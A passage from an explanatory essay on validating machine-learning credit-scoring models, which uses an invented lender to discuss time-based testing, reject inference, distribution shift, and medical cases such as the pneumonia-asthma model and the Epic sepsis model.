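A random split puts loans from the same month in both the training and test data. The model can then learn patterns specific to that month, such as the effect of a promotion that attracted risky borrowers, which will not help it with next year's applicants. *TabReD* (2024) compared random and time-based splits of equal size on industrial datasets and found that the ranking of methods changed. Boosted trees did relatively better on the random splits, perhaps because they exploited such patterns.

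Splitting the loans by date is not quite enough because, as Liashkov and colleagues point out, nobody would have known the outcome of a loan made just before the cut-off when the test period began. Suppose the lender counts defaults within 24 months and tests on loans made in 2024. On 1 January 2024 it had full outcomes only for loans made before January 2022, so its training data should stop there. The two-year gap makes the test harder and more realistic. Gayler (2006), a credit-scoring practitioner, reports in *Comment* that the oldest loans behind a model are commonly three years old when the lender starts using it, and that the lender may then use it for another three years or more.

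Such a test still covers only changes that have already happened, so it can't show how the model will perform in conditions absent from the lender's records.

### Whether the target is the right one

A model can predict its target accurately and still be the wrong model to use. In the best-known case, US health systems used a commercial tool to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that such tools often predict future medical spending as a proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues found that this disadvantaged Black patients, who had less access to care and so cost less than equally sick white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist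 and Research Approach*.

A held-out test would not have revealed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. The percentages come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so they may not apply elsewhere. But any held-out test has the same limitation, because it can only compare predictions with the outcome the developer chose.

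In credit, the outcome is usually default. David Hand (2006) observes in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that lenders commonly define default as three months in arrears, although four months might be more useful if economic conditions changed. The invented lender should repeat its comparison with two or three definitions, and also compare the models' losses in dollars, because a borrower who stops paying in the second month usually costs far more than one who stops in the twentieth. If the 240 defaults that the boosted trees avoid were mostly late ones costing $4,000 each, the saving would be $960,000 a year instead of $1.44 million.

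### Checking calibration

Boosted trees often need a calibration check more than scorecards do. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) found that logistic regression produced better calibrated probabilities than XGBoost, and fewer extreme ones.

For the invented lender, poor calibration would mainly make the budget wrong. If the boosted trees predicted a default rate of 4.0% for the people they approved and the true rate was 4.6%, the lender would plan for 2,400 defaults a year and get 2,760. It would set aside $2.16 million too little, more than the $1.44 million it hoped to save. If the developers correct the probabilities afterwards, they should fit the correction on loans outside the final test set.

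### Hand's argument that the gains are partly illusory

Hand argues that even a properly measured gain may not appear in practice. His first point is that returns diminish, because a simple model captures the largest patterns in the data and leaves less for a complex one to add. For ten randomly selected datasets, he compared the best published result with that of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that gives each input a weight and adds them up. On a dataset called Pima, always guessing the more common class gave an error rate of 35.0%. The linear method reduced this to 22.1% and the best method to 19.8%, so the linear method achieved 85% of the best method's improvement, the lowest share among the ten datasets.

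His second point is that the remaining gain depends on fine details of the data, which are less likely to last than the broad patterns. He tested this on unsecured 24-month loans that a large UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He built a linear rule and a decision tree on 2,500 early customers and applied both to later ones. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade around the 40,000th customer. The bank had to wait two years for outcomes, so it could first have used either model at about that point, and the tree's advantage would have existed mainly before launch.

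The journal published several replies. Friedman (2006), a Stanford statistician who helped develop boosting, accepted most of Hand's premises in *Comment* but not his conclusion. He objected that costs depend on the number of errors, not on the share of the possible improvement. A postal service whose machine misreads twice as many zip codes pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail. In six of Hand's ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best one. Friedman also pointed out that developers can make a modern model fit its training data less closely if they expect conditions to change. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, wanted more real cases of complex models failing, and noted that a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot of money. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supplied more evidence for simple rules but also described a way to compare models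 when the costs of errors are unknown.

Gayler sided with Hand, arguing that lenders gain so much from better predictions that competition would force them all to adopt a superior technique, yet most still used simple regression. That argument was reasonable in 2006, but it now counts against Hand because boosted trees have become common in credit scoring. In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed that there had been real advances and claimed only that people had exaggerated their practical value.

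Later evidence supports the milder claim. In the civil war papers, for example, careful testing removed the advantage. But Hand's UK example used a single tree trained on 2,500 customers, a much weaker method than boosted trees trained on hundreds of thousands of loans. Nubank's transformer also kept its lead on later data, although six months is short compared with the years for which lenders use a model. Hand's argument is a good reason for the invented lender to insist on a test with later loans, but the lender can't use it to predict the result.

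### The applicants on whom the models disagree

Suppose the lender has made all these checks and now tests both models on 20,000 new applications. Each approves 12,000. They agree on most of them:

| Approved by | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 10,500 | 480 | 4.6% |
| Scorecard only | 1,500 | 120 | 8.0% |
| Boosted trees only | 1,500 | 72 | 4.8% |

The 10,500 applicants in the first row get a loan under either model, so they add the same 480 defaults to both totals. The whole advantage comes from replacing the 1,500 applicants in the second row with the 1,500 in the third, which avoids 48 defaults.

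Some of that difference could be luck. In a group of n borrowers who each default with probability p, the number of defaults has a standard error of √(np(1 − p)). This is 10.5 for the second row and 8.3 for the third. The standard error of the difference is √(10.5² + 8.3²), or about 13.4, which gives a 95% interval of about 22 to 74 defaults.

The lender receives five times as many applications in a year, so the boosted trees would avoid 240 defaults a year (interval about 109 to 371) and save $1.44 million (interval about $0.65 million to $2.2 million). The advantage is probably real, but the lender knows its size only roughly.

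It would be even less certain of the advantage if it compared the totals, 600 defaults against 552, as though they came from two separate groups of 12,000 people. The standard error would then be 33 and the interval would run from −17 to 113, which includes zero. Counting only the disagreements removes the chance variation among the 10,500 people the models have in common.

The interval assumes that borrowers default independently and that the lender tested one candidate once. Suppose the developers had tried 20 versions, none better than the scorecard, and reported the best. If each version disagreed with the scorecard on as many applicants as this candidate did, and the versions' errors were independent, the best would appear to avoid about 25 defaults on average, worth $750,000 a year. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for a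 good part of the 48 avoided defaults.

Many researchers do not calculate an interval. Kapoor and Narayanan found no measure of uncertainty in 9 of the 12 civil war papers. In one of them, the test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the reported AUC of 0.85 had a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

The lender would not normally have the third row's default count of 72. If it was using the scorecard when these 1,500 people applied, it refused them all, and nobody knows how many would have defaulted. The 72 must then be an estimate, probably from the boosted trees themselves.

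If those applicants would have defaulted at 8%, the third row would also have 120 defaults, and the gain would be zero. Each extra percentage point in their default rate adds 15 defaults to the test and reduces the annual saving by $450,000. The interval of $0.65 million to $2.2 million doesn't include this uncertainty, because its calculation assumes the lender observed the 72 defaults.

The estimate is probably too low, because the boosted trees learned only from people the scorecard had approved. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that tree-based models cannot extrapolate beyond the values they were trained on. If the lender has never approved anyone with more than four late payments, its trees will treat an applicant with nine as if they had four. Staff may also have approved a few people with poor files because of something not in the file, such as a reassuring call to an employer. Those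 people may repay more often than refused applicants whose files look the same.

A lender can also lose knowledge over time. In an example that Stine credits to Hand, a lender discovers that people who drive white cars are poor risks and stops lending to them. A few years later, its data include no such borrowers, so a new model does not treat driving a white car as a sign of risk.

Kozodoi and colleagues could measure the problem because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 applicants in Spain at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted normally. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applicants. If we assume it accepted 30%, these figures imply that about 78% of those it refused would have fallen that far behind. These were very risky small loans, and the gap would probably be narrower at an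 ordinary bank.

### Reject inference

Reject inference methods fill in the missing outcomes by assumption. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models with several of these methods and tested the models on Monedo's randomly approved loans. The last column gives the average bad rate if the lender approved the safest 20 to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | What it assumes | AUC | Bad rate |
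|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Accepted borrowers are enough to learn from | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | None would have repaid | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by predicted score (hard cut-off) | A model of accepted borrowers also works for refused ones | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Give more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them | People with similar files behave alike | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Assign a bad rate to each score band (parcelling) | The analyst can guess how much riskier they are | 0.804 | 24.0% |
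| Model approval and default together (Heckman) | Unrecorded influences follow a particular statistical form | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Label only selected cases (bias-aware self-learning) | A cautious model can label some of them correctly | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The established methods made very little difference. Labelling every refused applicant as bad did serious damage, since roughly a fifth of them would have repaid. The researchers' own method did best. It sets aside refused applicants who are too unlike the accepted ones, and labels only those for whom a logistic regression gives a confident prediction. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers were testing their own method and used only one lender's data.

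Kozodoi and colleagues had more success when they used refused applicants to test a model. They assign each refused applicant a random outcome, with a probability taken from an earlier score, then calculate the model's performance and repeat this many times. The average typically fell within 0.011 of the true AUC, compared with an error of 0.123 when testing on accepted borrowers alone.

The method would help the invented lender less, because the result depends on which model's scores the lender uses. The old scorecard rates everyone in the disputed group as riskier than anyone it approved, so its scores would make the boosted trees look worse than the scorecard. The boosted trees' own scores would simply reproduce the 4.8%. Either way, the lender would be assuming what it was trying to find out.

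### Approving some applicants at random

The alternative is to lend to some of these people and see how many default. About 7,500 applicants a year are refused under the scorecard but would be approved under the boosted trees. The lender could approve a random 1,000 of them. If 48 default, the 95% interval for the group's default rate is about 3.5% to 6.1%, which rules out 8%. If 80 default, there is probably no advantage. The lender needs no experiment for the people it would stop approving, because it already lends to them.

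At $6,000 each, 48 defaults would cost the lender $288,000 and 80 would cost $480,000, before subtracting the interest from those who repay. That is between a fifth and a third of the saving it expects in a year. Borrowers may also end up with debts they can't pay and a damaged credit record.

The trial requires fewer assumptions than reject inference, but staff must not overrule the random choice, or the sample will again be skewed toward the people they trusted. The loans must have the same size and terms as ordinary ones, and the applicants must resemble those who will apply later. The lender also has to wait 24 months for the full result.

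The lender could instead choose the 1,000 at random from all 40,000 people it refuses each year. Only about 190 would then belong to the disputed group, too few to distinguish 4.8% from 8% reliably, and the others would probably default more often. But the lender would get outcomes for kinds of applicant it has never approved, which it could use to train its next model.

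## How models that validated well have failed in use

Even if the boosted trees pass all these checks, they could do worse in use than in testing, because next year's applicants may differ from past ones or because the model may rely on a pattern that holds only in the lender's records. The best-documented failures of this kind come from hospitals, where outcomes are known within days and outside researchers can often get the data. Some of the models that failed there were simple, although people often cite these failures as arguments against opaque models.

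### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. In the usual notation, x is the information the model has about a case and y is the outcome. For the lender, x is the application file and y is whether the borrower defaults. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) distinguish three kinds of shift in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases, written P(x). Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, or P(y). Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), the chance of the outcome for cases with the same information.

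Suppose 10,000 of the 60,000 people the scorecard approves have short credit histories and default at 10%, while the other 50,000 default at 4%. That makes 3,000 defaults, an overall rate of 5.0%. The table shows how each kind of shift could change these rates.

| Change | Short history | Long history | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 4% | 5.0% |
| Covariate shift: 20,000 people now have short histories | 10% | 4% | 6.0% |
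| Label shift: defaults double, but defaulters' files look the same as before, and so do repayers' | 19% | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| Concept shift: people with long histories default twice as often | 10% | 8% | 8.3% |

After the covariate shift, a model that predicts 10% and 4% is still right about both groups, and the lender has more high-risk customers. The model is more likely to be wrong if the new applicants resemble few people in the training data. After the label shift, the model's probabilities are about half what they should be, but its AUC stays the same, because AUC compares defaulters with repayers and neither group's files have changed. The lender can correct the probabilities by recalibrating the model. After the concept shift, the model is wrong about one group and right about the other, so raising every estimate by the same factor won't fix the errors.

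The lender can detect a change in P(x) as soon as applications come in, but to detect a change in P(y given x) it needs outcomes, which take up to 24 months. It will rarely face only one kind of shift. The overall default rate changes in every row below the first, and Gardner and colleagues point out that almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of the three kinds.

### Missed payments during the pandemic

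The meaning of a data column can also change while its name stays the same. Under the CARES Act, which the US Congress passed in March 2020, a lender that let a borrower postpone payments had to keep reporting the account as current if it had been current before. A borrower with a clean recent record might therefore have stopped paying.

Suppose that 90% of applicants with clean records were still paying and would default at 3%, while 10% had postponed payments under pandemic relief and would default at 15% once the relief ended. The group's default rate would be 4.2%, but a model trained on pre-pandemic loans would predict 3%. A model trained on loans from 2020 would instead treat borrowers as safe when the relief was keeping them from defaulting.

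The scorecard and the boosted trees both use this column, so both would make the error. Staff could have foreseen it with either model by reading the law. They could then look up how many points the scorecard gives for a clean record and reduce them. Correcting the boosted trees would require them to retrain the model or adjust its output, and then test what else had changed.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

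The most often cited case began with a US research project in the 1990s. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model for identifying pneumonia patients at such low risk of dying that doctors could treat them at home. The researchers had records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. Among the tenth of test patients that each model rated safest, about 435 people, seven of the eight models were wrong about no more than two. Over a wider range, the models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

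One of the methods in the project produced readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this method learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

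A held-out test could not have revealed the danger, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. Testing at a new hospital would not have helped either if that hospital treated asthma the same way. Cooper and colleagues said their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They could have checked this directly by sending patients home at random, but they considered that unethical.

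Whether the asthma rule is an error depends on how the model is used. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the slides for a later talk, describes the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care, and its prediction does not change that care.

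The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset the network's AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and on the data with 14,199 patients its AUC was about 0.02 higher. The researchers still chose logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it. Nobody had confirmed that the network had learned the pattern, but Caruana and colleagues infer that it must have, since a simpler method had. The researchers knew ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma column, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned that might harm patients.

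Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same patients with additive models. They also tried to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 patients from the following year for testing, and 3,956 inputs. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
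| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with combined terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosting (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table omits the neural network, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put it about level with the best additive model. The hospitals would have lost little or no accuracy by using a model they could read.

The additive model had learned that asthma lowers risk, and its graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients also got earlier or more intensive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the researchers believe the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern too. They did not notice it in the 1990s because the rule-based method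 produced no rule about it. So the readable model did not reveal everything the network might have learned.

The invented lender could have a similar problem. Suppose its staff phone every borrower with a previous default a few days before each payment is due, and these borrowers then default less often than others. A model trained on the records would treat a previous default as a good sign. If the lender stopped phoning the people the model rated as safe, many of them would miss payments. Anyone who read a scorecard that gave extra points for a previous default would find it odd.

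### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model relies on information that predicts the outcome in its training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Unlike leaked data, this information may be available when someone uses the model, so checking when it was recorded will not expose the shortcut.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

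The training images came from two hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUC of 0.861. The network could have used this shortcut, since a similar network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital gave no advantage, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

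Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and varied how the pneumonia cases were split between the sources while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the two training sources. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one source, the network's score improved on new images from the training sources, but not in Indiana. This supports the explanation better than the network's ability to recognise a hospital does, because the researchers changed only the difference in rates.

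The size of the drop is uncertain because only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana images showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained on images from just one of the two hospitals did significantly worse at the other hospital, but not significantly worse in Indiana.

The problem recurred when researchers tried to detect COVID-19. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. Networks trained on images from a single region also did much worse elsewhere, although the researchers had expected those images to offer fewer shortcuts.

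Nobody had to understand the inside of a network to discover this. The invented lender could run the same check if it gets some applications from branches and others from a broker whose customers default far more often. A model that recognised the broker's customers would have a high AUC on the combined data, so the lender should also calculate the AUC for each channel. A scorecard could rely on the same shortcut. The lender would notice if the scorecard gave points for the channel itself, but perhaps not if it gave them for a trait common only among the broker's customers.

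### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells patient-record software, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had tested it at three sites and reported a 95% interval for the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*.

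University of Michigan researchers found a much lower AUC, 0.63, when they tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study. The meta-analysis, which covered more than 900,000 cases, later found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

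Part of the disagreement was about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that using antibiotics as an input may also have contributed to the poor results. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by relying on those orders without adding to what doctors know.

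This first version was a logistic regression, the same type of model as a credit scorecard, and was opaque only because Epic kept it secret. If Epic had published the weights, a hospital could have seen that antibiotics raised the score, but it would still have needed its own patients' outcomes to learn that the AUC was 0.63.

In 2022 Epic replaced its sepsis model with boosted trees, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The more complex model did better at all four. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version without local adjustment at three hospitals around Boston.

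| Version | Evaluation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logistic regression) | Epic, three sites | 0.76 to 0.83 (95% interval) |
| 1 | Wong, Otles and colleagues | 0.63 |
| 1 | Meta-analysis | 0.65 |
| 1 | Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| 2 (boosted trees) | Epic, three sites | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| 2 | Wong, Currey and colleagues, four systems | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues, one result per stay | 0.86 |
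| 2 | Tuttle and colleagues, one result per prediction | 0.62 |

Epic also addressed other problems in the first version and allowed local adjustment, so the improvement does not show that boosted trees are better than logistic regression for this purpose. But because the more complex replacement did better, it is hard to blame the first version's failure on complexity.

The last two rows come from the same patients and the same scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. To get one result per stay, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. This method overstates the model's performance because it discards false alarms that came more than eight hours before sepsis, and because patients without sepsis typically stayed for only about five hours, which left little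 time for a false alarm. To get one result per prediction, they compared the recent scores each hour with whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours.

At the alert level that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the researchers counted six false alerts for every true one by hospital stay and 24 by individual prediction. Staff receive alerts one at a time, so the higher number is closer to their experience. Many hospitals silence further alerts for a patient after the first one. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm often suppressed a later, correct alert.

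Wong, Currey and colleagues also measured individual predictions and got better results, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local adjustment may explain some of the difference. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert level could get far too many alerts or miss many cases.

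### When a model's decisions change the outcomes

Feedback occurs when people act on a model's predictions and so change the outcomes later used to judge or retrain it. With sepsis, this can make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert, and the researchers would then count the alert as correct.

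They acknowledge this problem but think it was small, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and the rate of sepsis did not change after the new one arrived. Tuttle and colleagues avoided it by collecting scores that staff did not see. Their result per stay, 0.86, is within the range at the other four systems, which is mildly reassuring.

Feedback can also make a good model look bad. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Retraining the model on such cases would teach it to give similar patients lower scores.

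A lender that sets interest rates by risk can help make its model's predictions come true. It charges more to a borrower whom the model rates as risky, the higher payments make default more likely, and a default then appears to confirm the rating. A held-out test on the lender's own loans would count that as an accurate prediction. The invented lender's main feedback problem is that it never learns whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Its trial of random approvals addresses this.

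### Equal scores, different behaviour

The lender's two versions of its boosted trees were equally accurate but disagreed about 6,000 applicants, and they might also react differently to a recession. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The training data and the held-out test do not determine which of many equally accurate models the developer ends up with, and those models may behave very differently in use.

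In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models to recognise tumour tissue in microscope slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. This variation remained when the researchers averaged each type of model over ten training runs. Artificially altering the training images reduced it but did not remove it.

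A developer who tested these models only on the familiar slides would have had no reason to prefer one to another. A stress test can provide a reason by measuring each model on data chosen or altered to represent a particular difficulty, such as slides from another hospital. The hypothetical lender could test both versions of its boosted trees on loans from the last recession, on each region separately, and on real applications with every income reduced by 10%. If one version rated thousands of people as safer when their incomes fell, and the other still gave sensible estimates, the lender would know to keep the second.

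Such tests cover only the problems someone has anticipated. Interpretable models can also be underspecified, as with Rudin's equally accurate decision trees, but the differences between such models are easier to see.

### Whether the more accurate model stays ahead

Miller and colleagues found that the tumour slides were an exception. They trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on image tasks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. In most of the tasks, models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, and the results lay close to a straight line once the researchers had rescaled the accuracies. For satellite images, they trained models on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on pictures from 2016 to 2018. Across 162 models, accuracy on the earlier period accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on the later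 one.

Accuracy usually fell on the shifted data. But on a standard set of small photographs, the same line related accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data for both neural networks and older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours. If simple methods were more robust, they would have lain above that line. This is indirect evidence about scorecards, because no one can read a logistic regression on thousands of pixels.

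Gardner and colleagues ran a similar comparison of 19 methods on 15 tasks, using tables of data, and found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. That figure pools all the tasks, and some are easier than others under both conditions, which would produce a correlation even if the best method for each task changed after the shift. Boosted trees held up about as well as any of the newer methods, including those designed to withstand shifts, which tended to narrow the gap between the two accuracies by doing worse on familiar data. The comparison included no scorecard, additive model or logistic regression, so it can't show whether boosted trees hold up as well as a scorecard.

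One of the benchmark's 15 tasks used the home equity loans from the FICO challenge. Gardner and colleagues trained models on applicants in one part of the range of an existing risk rating and tested them on applicants in another. The accuracy of the best boosted trees fell by 22.6 percentage points, the second-largest drop in the benchmark. The drop was only 1.3 points when the task was to predict people's incomes in a different region of the country.

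The loan result shows the risk of lending to kinds of people absent from the model's training data, but it overstates the drop in accuracy a lender should expect in an ordinary year. The people in the test data differed greatly from those in the training data, and the benchmark included only tasks in which accuracy fell clearly. Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that were right, can also fall when the default rate changes, even if the model still ranks people well. Across the benchmark, accuracy fell most on tasks where the rate of the outcome had changed most.

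The lender should not assume that its boosted trees will do worse than the scorecard in new conditions just because they are more complex. But they may not stay ahead, since the decision tree in Hand's study of UK loans lost its lead.

### Whether opacity causes failures or hides them

These cases give little support for banning opaque models on the grounds that opacity causes models to fail. Logistic regression, a rule-based method and an additive model all learned that asthma lowers risk, because the pattern was in the data. Epic's first sepsis model was a secret logistic regression, and its successor, which used boosted trees, did better. Pandemic relief changed the meaning of a column that any credit model might use. The X-ray networks fit the argument better, since a complex model can pick up traces of a hospital that no analyst would have put in a table, but they were not compared with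 an interpretable model. Published failures are also a poor guide to how often models fail, because researchers have less reason to write about a model that worked.

Faults can take longer to find in a model that cannot be explained. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma pattern before any patient came to harm, because one of their methods produced rules they could read. They recognised the chest-pain pattern only about twenty years later, when they had a readable model that contained it. With the network alone, they could have compared its predictions for the same patient with and without asthma, but they would first have had to suspect that it handled asthma wrongly.

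Reading the model mattered less in the other cases. Researchers discovered the failures of the X-ray networks and the first sepsis model by testing the models on new patients, which they could have done with any kind of model. The published test of that sepsis model came three years after its release. Secrecy may have contributed to the delay, but hospitals had their own patients' records throughout and could have tested the model on them sooner.

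Opacity therefore matters most where new outcomes arrive slowly or contain the same misleading pattern as the old ones. Credit outcomes arrive slowly, and the hypothetical lender waits up to 24 months for full results. If a hidden error in the boosted trees raised the default rate among approved borrowers by one percentage point for a year, the lender would lose $3.6 million. That is more than the $1.44 million a year it expects to save by replacing the scorecard, and ten times the $360,000 by which the boosted trees beat the additive model.

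If staff would have caught the error by reading the simpler model, the boosted trees are worth choosing over the old scorecard only if the chance of such an error is below 40% a year, and over the additive model only if it is below 10%. None of these studies estimates that chance, and the lender can't calculate it from a held-out test.

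## Whether reliability can stand in for understanding

The lender can't calculate the chance of a hidden error, but it can gather more evidence about how well the boosted trees work. Several philosophers argue that enough such evidence can justify relying on a model nobody understands. They write mostly about medicine, and their arguments apply only partly to lending.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

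Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on things they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium to stabilise mood for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. Their judgement can be just as hard to explain. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient with several illnesses often goes beyond the trial evidence, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently.

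London adds that doctors have sometimes harmed patients by trusting a plausible explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and retinol got cancer more often than those who did not, and more of them died.

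London thinks that where causal knowledge is this patchy, tested accuracy should count for more than explanation, and a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice". In his view, even the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for anything else. He wants regulators to approve a model for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and only after developers have compared it with existing practice in trials that measure patient outcomes.

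### What a drug trial measures

Most opaque models lack evidence that acting on their predictions improves outcomes, and this gap is easy to overlook. In a randomised drug trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so a large enough difference between the groups shows what the drug did. A held-out test only compares predictions with outcomes that followed from earlier decisions, so it does not show what would happen if people acted on the predictions. Acting on a prediction can do harm even when the prediction is correct.

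By London's own figures, about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the last and largest stage of trials, fail there. All of them had looked promising in earlier work. A good held-out result is more like that earlier work than like a successful phase III trial, so the history of aspirin is a poor defence of a model whose only support is a high AUC.

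The invented lender could run something close to a drug trial by randomly assigning each application to one of the two models. With default rates of 5.0% and 4.6%, it would need about 45,000 loans per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is a year and a half of lending, followed by a 24-month wait. Most of those loans would go to people whom both models approve, which is wasteful. If the lender studied only applicants on whom the models disagree, it would need about 900 loans from each of the two groups, so its planned trial of 1,000 random approvals is about the right size.

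Even that trial would measure only what the lender gains, because a count of defaults leaves out the good borrowers whom the model wrongly refuses. Those borrowers lose a loan while the lender keeps the savings, whereas in a drug trial the patients who take the risk are also the ones who may benefit.

*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a medical version of the same problem. If an algorithm exaggerates how serious a cancer is, a surgeon may remove a tumour that would never have threatened the patient's health. The patient recovers, and nobody can tell that the operation was unnecessary. The paper argues that only randomised trials can expose such overtreatment. The lender's random approvals would likewise expose wrongful refusals, but only among the kinds of applicant they included.

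### A diagnostic system that beat physicians

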